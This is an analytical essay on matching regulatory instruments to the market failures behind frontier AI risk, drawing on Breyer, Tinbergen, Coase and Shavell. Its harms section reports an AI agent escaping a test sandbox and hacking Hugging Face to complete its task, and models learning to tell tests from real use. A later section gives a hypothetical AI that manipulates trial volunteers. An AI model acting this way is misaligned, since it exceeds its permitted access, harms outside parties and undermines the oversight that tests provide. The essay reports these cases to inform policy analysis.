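# Matching Regulatory Instruments to the Failures Behind Frontier AI Risk

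## Frontier AI risk and the instruments available to regulators

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, reason, produce software and operate a computer, while older AI programs did one job, such as reading X-rays. A few companies train these models, and it is hard to predict what a new model will be able to do. To reduce the resulting risks, governments can use the law to make companies pay for harm, make them publish what they know, set technical rules, require permission in advance, or limit all competitors at once. A long line of work in law and economics holds that the choice among these tools should depend on why companies would otherwise take too much risk.

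### Which models count, and who builds them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The models that meet this definition therefore change over time. Legislators prefer a fixed threshold of training compute, the arithmetic a computer performs while a model learns, because compute is "easy to count and hard to fake", as Rijo puts it in *Explaining frontier model* (2026). The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York.

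A model's developer is the company that trains it, not the businesses that build products on it or the people who use it. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. That cost keeps the number of developers small. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but still called the market highly oligopolistic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the market. In October 2026 Meta launched models that it says can compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class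 AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. Although regulators deal with only a few companies at the frontier, they therefore have little time before comparable models are widely available.

### The harms at issue

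An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was running a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). The agent compromised accounts on four services in all (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the agent had a task to complete and cheated, and he disagreed with headlines that called it rogue. If he is right, an agent with an assigned goal and weak containment can do this kind of damage without any hostile aim.

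Other harms are intentional. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can work out the flaw from that code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned unshipped fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Biological weapons are the graver worry. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

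Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is the most disputed of the harms. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence from before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. The Hugging Face break-in, which came after that judgement, was a single containment failure and falls far short of loss of control, but it shows that an agent can get past a barrier its developer intended to contain it.

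Models also cause ordinary accidents in use when they invent facts, write faulty code or give bad advice. Scale makes these accidents a frontier problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies rely on, and point out that a single weakness in it could make countless other systems fail at once, even if the model has no special power to cause catastrophe.

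### Why economists ask for a reason

Economists don't consider a technology's potential for harm enough reason to regulate it, since cars and ladders do harm too. According to Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?*, buyers and sellers in a market that works well know what they are trading and bear all the costs and benefits themselves, so they already have reason to take sensible care, and a rule mostly adds expense. Regulators also make mistakes, keep rules that have outlived their use, and come under the influence of the industries they oversee. Brookings gives the example of American energy projects, where a federal environmental review takes a median of 3.5 years, and judges that the cost of delay now far exceeds the local harms the reviews were meant to prevent.

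A case for regulation should therefore identify a market failure, meaning a specific reason why private decisions go wrong. Naming the failure also helps regulators avoid what the American jurist Stephen Breyer called a mismatch, a tool that leaves the original problem in place. The Brookings list contains four market failures: market power, externalities, information asymmetries and the tragedy of the commons. Market power is mainly a matter for competition law, while the other three bear directly on AI safety. The tragedy of the commons is relevant as one case of a wider collective action problem. Very large harms pose a further difficulty.

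An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and that the decision-maker therefore ignores. The textbook example is a factory that dumps chemical waste into a river and harms a fishery downstream. Hugging Face was in the fishery's position in July 2026, when an OpenAI test that it had no part in broke into its systems.

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something about a risk that another party needs in order to act, as when the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer does not. A frontier developer knows its own test results and how models that it uses only in-house behave, and it has commercial reasons to keep much of this private. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) warns that governments may find internal use in particular hard to observe.

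In a collective action problem, parties that each act sensibly alone produce a result that all of them would rather avoid. For example, each fishing boat gains by catching more fish today, but when every boat does so, the stock collapses. Similarly, an AI developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, so all developers may test less than they would prefer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies this race for market share among frontier developers. It also identifies a reputation problem, in which one company's disaster, an "AI Three Mile Island", would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but no company has reason to protect that reputation on everyone's behalf. It is uncertain how strongly competition pushes developers to test less. According to economic research described by the University of Chicago Harris School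 (2026), incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety first.

A tail catastrophe is a rare harm so large that it dominates expected losses and exceeds what the responsible party could pay. The owner of a dam above a town could cause one, and so could the developer of a model capable of helping someone start an epidemic. Lawyers call such parties judgment-proof. Once the damage exceeds their assets, further damage costs them nothing, so the threat of liability gives them too little reason to take care.

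These failures overlap, but imagining each condition removed in turn helps to distinguish them. If a single company built all frontier AI, the race would disappear but the externality would remain. If outsiders knew everything the developer knows, some of the harm would still fall on people who never dealt with the developer. If courts made developers compensate every victim in full, that would address the externality except where the harm exceeded what the developer could afford to pay, as it would with tail risks.

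### The instruments

Lawyers sort regulatory instruments by whether they apply before harm occurs (ex ante) or after it (ex post). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classifies licensing and pre-release testing as ex ante and incident reporting as ex post. Liability is partly both, since courts award damages after harm but the prospect of paying them changes conduct beforehand.

The table shows who acts under each instrument, at what point, and through which channel the instrument reaches a developer's behaviour.

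| Instrument | Who acts | When | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims sue and a court orders payment | Ex post, with a deterrent effect earlier | Money |
| Disclosure | The developer reports; users, the public or a regulator respond | Ex ante for plans and test results, ex post for incidents | Information |
| Standards | A regulator or standards body writes the rule and the developer follows it | Ex ante | Technique |
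| Audits | An outside party checks claims or conduct | Mostly ex ante, at intervals | Information |
| Licensing | An authority grants or refuses permission | Ex ante | Permission |
| Insurance | An insurer sets the price and terms, then pays claims | Price and terms ex ante, payment ex post | Money, sometimes technique |
| Common limits | Legislatures, states or competitors bind everyone at once | Ex ante | Permission |

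Liability is the duty to compensate victims. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to decide what reasonable care was. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

Disclosure is a duty to tell users, the public or a regulator specified facts. In some American states, for example, agents who sell a house must reveal the material defects they know about. The duty relies on the buyer to respond and does not require anyone to repair the defects. For frontier AI, the facts might be test results, safety plans or reports of serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains the European reporting duty partly as a remedy for the information asymmetry between frontier companies and outsiders.

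A standard governs the activity itself. It may prescribe a method (encrypt the model's parameters), a result (the model must refuse a given share of dangerous requests) or a way of managing risk (name a responsible officer and keep a written plan). These types differ in how much freedom they leave the developer and in what the rule-writer needs to know.

An audit is an outside party's check that a developer's claims or conduct meet a standard. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for formal reviews of a model's performance or a company's compliance, including reviews the company carries out itself. Either way, an auditor needs something to check against, so audits usually accompany a standard or a disclosure duty.

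Licensing makes an activity illegal until an authority permits it. An American drug maker must submit clinical results to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Nuclear plants are licensed more strictly. Each site needs an operating licence and is inspected continuously, and its operators must have formal training.

An insurer covers the cost of a client's accidents in return for a premium. This can weaken the client's incentive to take care, an effect economists call moral hazard. The insurer can counter this, acting somewhat like a private regulator, by charging careless clients more or by making precautions a condition of cover.

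A common limit binds all competitors at once, by law, agreement or treaty. American fisheries have an annual catch limit, and in many of them boats hold tradable shares of the total. The acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990 capped the combined emissions of power plants and let the plants trade allowances. Brookings reports that the programme cost about 83 percent less than originally expected. A limit on frontier AI could cap the size of training runs, or bar everyone from a particular activity until agreed safeguards exist.

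Preventing harm and responding to it afterwards both have drawbacks. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a response, as with an attack on critical infrastructure. But prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and a rule written for a technology with so many uses can easily restrict too much. Responding afterwards lets a society learn from what went wrong, but only after people have been harmed, and the victims must then recover their losses through slow and uncertain proceedings. People who each lose a little may never find it worth suing, even when their combined loss is large.

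None of these definitions ties an instrument to a particular failure, and the same failure can be addressed with different instruments. For example, American law requires disclosure when house buyers lack information, but something close to a licence when patients do.

### Models, uses or companies

Every rule also needs a trigger, the fact that brings someone under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish three types. A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model, usually its training compute. A use-based rule applies because of what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants. An entity-based rule applies because of the kind of company developing the AI. Their example is a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

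They argue for the third option. They consider training compute a poor proxy for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training compute was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold. Compute is also hard to count, because someone must decide whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to produce synthetic training data. A trigger based on dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. Some risks come from the company rather than the model, such as poorly guarded research secrets or a failure to vet staff.

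Their argument against use-based rules is that deception and similar faults arise during training, where users cannot see or fix them. Such rules also apply broadly. On their reading, a 2025 Texas bill could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Entity-based rules also have weaknesses, and Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They think the law can handle this, because banking regulators already look through such structures and the few companies concerned would be conspicuous. The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers below the threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured makes this objection more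 pressing than it was in 2025, although the lag alone does not show how many of the followers are small. Rules can also combine triggers, as in California and New York, where the heavier duties already depend on both a model's training compute and its developer's revenue.

The trigger determines which companies a rule covers but not what the rule requires. The same spending threshold could trigger a duty to publish test results or a regime as strict as the one for nuclear plants. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, attached two instruments to a single model-based trigger. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to submit safety plans, and the state could have sued them for damages if a lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or to more than $500 million in damage.

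## The argument for matching, and what can be said against it

The best-known case for choosing a regulatory tool to suit the failure is *Analyzing Regulatory Failure*, a 1979 article by Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court. Many would-be reformers of the time wanted better officials, better procedures or a different structure for the agencies. Breyer expected such changes to achieve little on their own, because the trouble often lay in the kind of regulation the agencies were applying. He returned to the argument in his 1982 book, *Regulation and Its Reform*. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI and quotes the book's description of regulatory failure as sometimes "a failure to correctly match the tool to the problem at hand".

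Breyer puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to intervene. He compares the market's defects with regulation as it works in practice, because every kind of regulation has typical defects too. Where a problem is serious, he would try taxes, incentives or disclosure before anything that dictates prices or products. He calls his pairings of failures and instruments tentative.

| Defect | Breyer's remedy |
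|---|---|
| Natural monopoly (one company can supply the whole market most cheaply) | Prices set from the company's costs |
| Windfall profits | Taxes or deregulation |
| Externalities such as pollution | Taxes, tradable rights or negotiation |
| "Excessive competition" | Deregulation, with antitrust law in reserve |
| Inadequate information | Disclosure |

The list omits races between developers and catastrophes that no company could pay for, so anyone who applies it to frontier AI has to extend it.

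### Airlines and trucks

To set prices from costs, a regulator adds up a company's operating costs, depreciation, taxes and a reasonable return on its investment, then chooses prices that bring in that total. The method gives the company little reason to become more efficient, but Breyer thought it tolerable for a single large supplier with steady costs and demand. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which dated from 1938, applied a version of it to airlines and also decided which companies could fly which routes.

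Airlines were not a natural monopoly. Ten large carriers flew more than 90 percent of domestic traffic, a newcomer could lease aircraft, and an existing carrier could open a new route cheaply. Because the Board kept the airlines from competing on price, they competed on service, with gourmet dinners and more flights than the popular routes needed. Transcontinental planes flew only 39 percent full, and fares rose to cover the empty seats.

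Airlines that flew only within California were outside the Board's control, so Breyer could compare their fares with the Board's. In 1975 the 456-mile flight from San Diego to San Francisco cost about $26. The Board's fare for the 399 miles from Boston to Washington was $42, over 80 percent more per mile. Even so, American Airlines estimated that it lost an average of $208 on each Boston–Washington flight. Passengers were paying the kind of price that the Board was supposed to prevent, and airlines were spending the money on flying half-empty planes.

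The airlines replied that California had better weather, denser traffic and different aircraft. Senate subcommittee staff checked each explanation and found that fuller planes were the main cause of the lower costs. Breyer had directed that staff, so he was not a neutral observer, but the staff sent their findings to the airlines for rebuttal before publishing them.

The controls also protected existing airlines. The Board admitted no new airline after 1950. United had about a fifth of the market in both 1938 and 1975, although the industry grew more than four-hundredfold in between.

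Breyer says less about trucking, where price floors originated in a complaint from the railways. The railways, whose prices were under federal control, objected that unregulated trucks could compete for their most lucrative business. Congress responded in 1935 by extending regulation to trucking, an industry that a driver with one vehicle could otherwise have entered. If there was a monopoly problem to begin with, it was in the railways.

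Congress ended the airline controls in 1978 and loosened those on trucking in 1980. Rose (2014), in *Learning from the Past*, reviews what economists learned from this period. Early studies confirmed many of the expected gains, particularly in industries where many companies could compete. The transition was still rough. Although fares adjusted quickly, low-cost airlines took decades to spread across the country, and several carriers went bankrupt after the attacks of September 2001. Congress had removed the remedy for a monopoly that did not exist, but it left in force the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft safety rules, which dealt with a different problem.

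### Natural gas

In the 1950s the price of American natural gas began to rise. Owners of gas that had been cheap to find stood to make a windfall by selling it at the higher price. The Federal Power Commission tried to pass this windfall to consumers by basing prices on costs, although gas production, like air travel, had many competing companies.

The Commission set a low price for old gas and a higher one for new gas, because a single low price would have discouraged drilling and a single high price would have left the windfall with the producers. But it set the higher price too low, partly because its cost figures were out of date. Pipelines charged their customers an average of the two prices, so customers paid less than new gas cost and wanted more than producers would supply. In 1976 and 1977 suppliers cut deliveries by about 20 percent. Breyer blames the price controls for only part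 of the shortage, because producers could also get better prices in markets that the Commission did not control.

The Commission then had to ration gas. It ranked uses by importance and cut off customers with interruptible contracts first, on the theory that they could switch to another fuel. The Piedmont Natural Gas Company then discovered that twenty of its interruptible customers were hospitals. Gas had more than 25,000 industrial uses, and no ranking could anticipate them all, so the Commission granted exceptions, held long hearings about them, and finally encouraged each pipeline to negotiate cuts with its customers. Breyer would instead have let the price rise and taxed the windfall.

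### Pollution

Pollution standards are a milder case, since limiting what a factory may emit does reduce the externality, but at a higher cost than necessary. Suppose two factories emit ten tonnes each and a government wants to halve the total. Removing a tonne costs the first factory $10 and the second $50. If a standard makes each factory remove five tonnes, the total cost is $300. If the government instead issues tradable rights to emit ten tonnes in all, the first factory can eliminate its emissions for $100 and sell its rights to the second. A tax can have a similar effect. It also gives both factories a reason to keep reducing emissions, whereas a company that has met a standard gains nothing by going further.

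Breyer's *Reforming Regulation*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, therefore recommends combining fairly simple rules with tax breaks or marketable rights. The 1990 acid rain programme later did much the same at a fraction of the expected cost. But an article in *The American Prospect*, a political magazine, credits the older health, safety and environmental rules with cleaner air and water and many saved lives, while conceding that some programmes failed badly. Breyer was less confident about replacing pollution standards than about abolishing airline controls, because someone would still have to decide how high to set the tax or how many rights to issue.

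### Four premises and a counting rule

Breyer does not lay his argument out in numbered steps, but the case for matching needs four premises:

1. Analysts can tell market failures apart.
2. Each instrument changes behaviour through a particular channel, such as money, information or permission.
3. An instrument whose channel does not reach the failure costs money and leaves the failure in place.
4. Governments can diagnose the failure and run the instrument that fits it.

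If all four are true, a government should identify the failure before it chooses the instrument.

In 1952, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen added the rule that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. Each target is like an equation, and each instrument is like an unknown that the government can set. When there are more equations than unknowns, there is usually no solution.

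Natural gas is an example. Let *c* be the cost of old gas and *p\** the price at which supply meets demand. The price *p* must equal *c* to remove the windfall and *p\** to prevent a shortage. If *c* is $1 and *p\** is $3, no single price can do both. With a tax *t* on old gas, the government can let the price rise to $3 and set *t* = *p\** − *c* = $2. The producer of old gas keeps $1, which covers its cost, and there is no shortage.

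The rule that a government needs at least as many instruments as targets applies to exact targets. Governments often want at least a certain amount of something instead, and one instrument can meet two minimums at once. Two instruments that affect the same behaviour in the same way count as one. The rule also doesn't show which instrument suits which target. For AI, it supports only the modest expectation that a law with a single instrument is unlikely to correct four different failures.

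### Telling failures apart

People can support the same rule for different reasons. Breyer imagines a debate about safety at work. One person thinks accidents harm people who had no part in the bargain between employer and worker, and another thinks workers do not know the risks. A third thinks workers know the risks but are too poor to insist on protection. The disagreement matters in practice because better information would solve the problem the second person sees but do nothing about the one the third sees. Once the three have stated their reasons, they can also look for evidence, for example by asking workers what they know.

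This premise therefore holds if analysts can work out which failure causes most of the harm, even when others are present, as they usually are with frontier AI.

"Excessive competition" is a harder test. Airlines and trucking companies used the phrase to defend controls on prices and entry. Breyer looked for a real problem behind it, found very little, and called the justification an empty box. Sometimes government subsidies had caused the price-cutting. In other cases, companies feared predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells below cost to drive out rivals, but antitrust law already dealt with that.

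The claim that AI developers are in a dangerous race resembles the airlines' argument, and established developers could use it for the same purpose. But low fares hurt airlines and pleased passengers, whereas developers that cut their testing to keep up with one another may harm people outside the industry. A government that hears this claim should therefore ask for evidence that competition reduces safety, not just profits.

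### Instruments and their channels

Companies subject to a rule often adjust whatever it does not cover. Airlines that could not cut fares, for example, served better dinners. Rose reports that the economist Gregory Crawford found that price regulation in American cable television generally lowered prices, but also appeared to go with poorer quality and less investment. An AI developer that had to pass a fixed set of safety tests might likewise prepare its models for those tests and neglect other dangers.

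Matching also has to be based on what an instrument makes people do, because its name can be misleading. Guha and colleagues point out that an "audit" law that mainly requires paperwork works like disclosure, while one that requires auditors to hold accreditation starts to resemble licensing.

A government unsure how strongly its instruments work also has good reason not to insist on one per failure. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that such a government will usually do better to use several, even for one target, because their errors can partly cancel out. His argument is fairly strong for frontier AI, which nobody has long experience of regulating. But it supports combining instruments only if each has some effect on the failure.

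### What a mismatch costs

The premise that a mismatched instrument leaves the failure in place is too strong as a general claim. Pollution standards cost more than they had to but did reduce pollution, while the airline controls cost passengers a great deal and corrected no identifiable failure. A safer claim is that a mismatched instrument corrects less of the failure for the same cost, and in bad cases none of it.

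The strongest evidence for Breyer's argument comes from controls on prices and market entry. Rose notes that governments rarely deregulated risk, health, product quality or environmental damage in the same period, although some made more use of market-based tools such as tradable permits. AI safety rules belong with this second group, so the record of pollution regulation is a better guide to them than that of airline regulation, and it gives less reason to fear an imperfect instrument.

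Switching to a different instrument can also disappoint. In the 1970s the Federal Communications Commission let new companies compete with AT&T for private long-distance lines, partly to avoid dividing AT&T's shared costs among its services. AT&T responded by cutting its prices, and the Commission then had to divide those costs anyway to judge whether the new prices were below cost.

Guha and colleagues call a mismatch in AI policy "vertical misalignment". They distinguish the value a government wants to protect, the objective it writes into a rule, and the behaviour the rule produces. A policy can go wrong between any two. If the worry is AI's carbon emissions, for example, a tax on AI computing leaves out every other source of carbon, and a general carbon tax would do better.

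Their main example is biological weapons. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that students without scientific training had obtained information relevant to causing a pandemic by using chatbots for an hour. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They argued that restricting language models might do less good than inspecting laboratories that make DNA to order and do not belong to the industry's screening consortium. Part of this argument is now weaker, because the developers' tests in 2025 were inconclusive and it is no longer safe to assume that models add little. The case for inspecting laboratories is unaffected, because an attacker needs biological material wherever the instructions come from.

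### Whether governments can do it

The last premise is the weakest. The Federal Power Commission could not find out what most of the gas it regulated was used for, and the customers who knew had reason to exaggerate their needs. Regulators of frontier AI face a similar difficulty, with fewer companies and a less familiar technology. According to Guha and colleagues, fewer than 1 percent of new PhDs in AI went into public service in 2022. At least eight federal agencies already regulate AI in some field, such as medical devices or hiring, and a new agency would have to coordinate with them or take over some of their powers.

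Some instruments require less knowledge from the government than others. A mistaken disclosure duty wastes effort but leaves companies and customers free to act as before, while a mistaken product rule can force everyone to do the wrong thing. One might conclude that a poorly informed government should use only the instruments that require less knowledge.

This works as long as those instruments reach the failure. If the danger is an epidemic whose damages no developer could pay, the suitable instrument may be approval in advance, which requires officials to judge whether a model is safe before anyone has used it. The instrument that fits best may then be the one the government is least able to run. Matching cannot resolve this conflict, but it can show what a government would need to learn, and which expertise it should hire, before it adopts the instrument.

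### Conflicts between values

Guha and colleagues add a problem that Breyer's scheme does not cover. A rule that serves its purpose well may still damage something else the public values, which they call "horizontal misalignment". Checking whether a program treats racial groups equally requires data about race, but privacy law encourages agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. Of 25 federal agencies that had to assess whether their programs were fair, 21 reported problems with data. Openness and security can also conflict. A ban on powerful open models might make catastrophic misuse less likely, but it would also make it harder for outside researchers to check those models for bias.

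Tinbergen's rule suggests a partial reply. Some conflicts arise because one instrument serves two goals, and adding another instrument can relieve them. For example, a trusted body could hold the data about race and release only the results of its checks. But other conflicts remain however many instruments a government has. Mathematicians have proved that some definitions of a fair algorithm cannot all be satisfied at once, so a legislature that wants several of them must choose.

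The objection therefore still holds as a limit on what matching can do. A well-matched instrument shows what it would take to correct a failure, but whether the correction is worth a loss of privacy or openness is a political decision. A precise diagnosis helps with that decision mainly by making clear what would be lost.

### AI as a "hyperobject"

A more radical objection is that AI is the wrong kind of thing to regulate. In *Governing Hyperobjects*, the economist Potts (2025) argues that AI is a "hyperobject", the philosopher Tim Morton's term for something so widely spread in space and time that nobody can observe it whole. Morton's leading example is global warming. Potts also argues that the standard list of market failures assumes objects with clear boundaries, identifiable owners and traceable effects.

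Potts's argument draws on control theory. To steer a system, a regulator must be able to observe it from outside, compare its condition with a target and adjust it. A central bank does this when it measures inflation and changes interest rates. Potts thinks regulators can't steer AI this way, because people now live inside a world that AI helps to shape and have no adequate model of the whole. He proposes that people and machines govern AI from within, by building rules into the software and networks through which it operates.

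Potts concedes that any particular AI system is easy to identify, contain and regulate. Frontier regulation deals with particular systems. It concerns a few companies, the models they train and the tests they run. A regulator can require a company to secure a model without understanding everything that AI will do to society.

His examples also count against his argument. A central bank is part of the economy it steers and has only rough models of it, yet it can influence inflation. The climate is as widely spread as anything on Morton's list, but the European Union puts a price on greenhouse gases from identifiable sources. Governments often influence a large system by acting on the few parts of it they can reach.

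The objection that AI is beyond regulation fails for AI as a whole, but it is stronger once a model is outside its developer's control. Thousands of people may run copies of an open-weight model, and the agents they run may interact in ways that no developer planned or can observe. Rules aimed at developers would come too late for that model. This gives governments a reason to act before release and to expect less from instruments that depend on tracing harm to its source.

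### Captured and ill-informed regulators

The oldest objection comes from public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with their own interests. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and shape it to their own benefit. If he was right, a careful diagnosis may make no difference, because the companies will influence the choice of instrument anyway. Trucking fits his theory well, since the railways wanted their competitors regulated.

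Breyer answers that his subject is whether a regulation is justified, whatever its origin. People who want a rule for selfish reasons still have to defend it as good for the public, and a clear account of the failure helps others judge that defence. This answer is correct but incomplete, because a government can show that regulation is justified and still pass the industry's preferred law.

Airline deregulation is better evidence. The airlines insisted that competition would not lower fares, but Congress abolished their protection anyway. The subcommittee that helped bring this about held eight days of public hearings and produced a report of some 250 pages. Breyer thought it was freer of the usual political ties because it did not normally oversee the Civil Aeronautics Board. He admits that airlines may have been a special case, with unusually simple issues and good timing. The case still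 shows that an industry can lose its hold on its regulator when someone documents what the arrangement costs.

The risk of capture also varies with the instrument. When the Board awarded routes, it weighed many factors in no fixed order of importance, and its staff described the results as random. Such discretion gives companies something to lobby for and makes the public suspect corruption. Officials have less direct contact with each company under a uniform tax rate. If two instruments would correct a failure equally well, a government should therefore prefer the one that leaves officials less room for favours.

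That advice doesn't help where only a discretionary instrument will work, so the objection still applies there. Licensing is the obvious example, and Guha and colleagues warn that it could entrench the companies already in the market. Companies can also influence which instrument a government adopts. Guha and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, which sold AI hiring tools, released its own program for auditing algorithms and then worked with a political consultancy to promote a New York City law requiring audits of such tools. The law may still be a good one. But a frontier developer could lobby in the same way, and officials assessing its proposal would depend on that developer for much of what they knew about its models.

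## Externalities and liability

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision creates for other people and that no price, contract or legal duty passes back to the decision-maker. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer *c*, reduces the developer's own expected losses (the sum of each possible loss times its probability) by *a*, and reduces everyone else's by *b*, which is the externality. Society gains from the measure if *a* + *b* is greater than *c*, but a purely self-interested developer will adopt it only if *a* is greater than *c*. Models can also create external benefits, as when people learn skills from a model that are worth far more to them than the developer can charge.

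Contracts and reputation partly protect a developer's customers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can ask for test results, insist on a warranty and change supplier if the model keeps making mistakes. The developer therefore bears some of the hospital's harm through lost sales. But customers often cannot judge the risk, and some chatbot users are children, so the protection is incomplete.

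Third parties have much less protection. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a chatbot that endorses a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which he kills her. A plaintiff made similar allegations against OpenAI in December 2025. A victim in the mother's position has no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel. Some customers, such as fraudsters, prefer models with weak safeguards, which expose outsiders to more risk, so competition for customers can make an externality worse.

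### Taxes, bargains and damages

The classic remedy is to tax a harmful activity by the amount of damage it does to others, which the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). If a factory's waste costs a fishery $100 a tonne, a tax of $100 a tonne gives the factory a reason to clean up every tonne it can clean for less.

Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the two sides might settle the matter themselves. Suppose the waste costs the fishery $100,000 a year and a filter costs $60,000. If the fishery has a legal right to clean water, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the fishery pays for the filter, because that is cheaper than losing the fish. The factory gets a filter either way, and the law determines only who pays for it.

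Coase knew that this result depends on clear rights and low bargaining costs, and that those costs are often high. With frontier AI, bargaining is usually impossible. Hugging Face could not have negotiated with OpenAI over the July 2026 security test because it did not know about the test, and nobody can identify in advance the people who will be defrauded with a future model's help.

Liability works like Pigou's tax, except that the company pays only if harm occurs. A company that must pay for every accident it causes faces an expected bill equal to the expected harm, which is also what a perfect tax would collect. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains why paying after the harm is often better. In practice, he points out, a tax on oil tankers would depend on something easy to measure, such as the amount of oil they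 carry, and would ignore the strength of each hull and the value of the fisheries along the route. Damages reflect both, because a court only has to measure the harm from the spill that happened.

In his model, a company spends *e* on precautions for each unit of its activity, and the expected harm to others, *y*(*e*), falls as *e* rises. The best level of care minimises *e* + *y*(*e*). If the tax is the same whatever precautions the company takes, the company spends nothing on them. Under liability, it minimises *e* + *q* × *y*(*e*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue. It therefore takes the best level of care when *q* is 1, and some care but too little when *q* is lower.

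Shavell therefore recommends full liability, plus a tax that covers only harm for which nobody sues. He suspects that a tax may be better for pollution of the air or large bodies of water, because each unit of a pollutant does similar harm no matter who emits it and victims can rarely prove where it came from.

A tax on training compute would have the same weakness as the tanker tax. Two developers that used the same amount of compute would pay the same, even if only one of them kept its agents in a secure test environment.

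### When damages change a decision

Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a $1 billion harm to outsiders from 4 percent to 1 percent by spending $20 million on containment. The expected harm would fall from $40 million to $10 million. That $30 million reduction exceeds the cost of containment, but without liability it saves the developer nothing. The table shows what happens when the developer has to pay for harm regardless of fault.

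| Rule | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving to the developer | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim recovers in full | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Half of the victims sue successfully | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million | No |
| Half sue successfully and receive double damages | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |

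In general, if victims recover only a share *q* of the total harm, applying a damages multiplier of 1/*q* restores the incentive.

How well the multiplier works depends on why *q* is low. If half of the victims of every accident sue, double damages make the developer pay $1 billion, which equals the harm. If instead investigators trace only half of all accidents to any developer, developers pay nothing for half of the accidents and $2 billion for each of the others. If investigators traced one accident in a hundred, a court would have to award $100 billion for it. As Shavell notes, such a sum may exceed the company's assets, in which case its expected payment is still less than the harm.

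Someone also has to estimate *q*. American courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only for outrageous conduct such as reckless indifference to others. A developer that took ordinary care but was hard to catch would not normally pay them, so legislators would probably have to introduce a true multiplier.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different use for extra damages. In his *Your AI Breaks It?*, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Weil would make the developer pay for their injuries and also for the far larger disaster that the same fault could have caused. He estimates that if there were 1,000 such incidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable one. With only ten incidents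 per catastrophe, punitive damages would probably not be enough. His proposal depends on a ratio that nobody knows, and on courts being able to estimate a disaster that did not happen.

### Shavell's four determinants

Governments can also regulate safety directly. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine whether liability or regulation is better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run. The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more, because a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it. The case for regulation is stronger when the injurer couldn't pay in full or might escape a suit.

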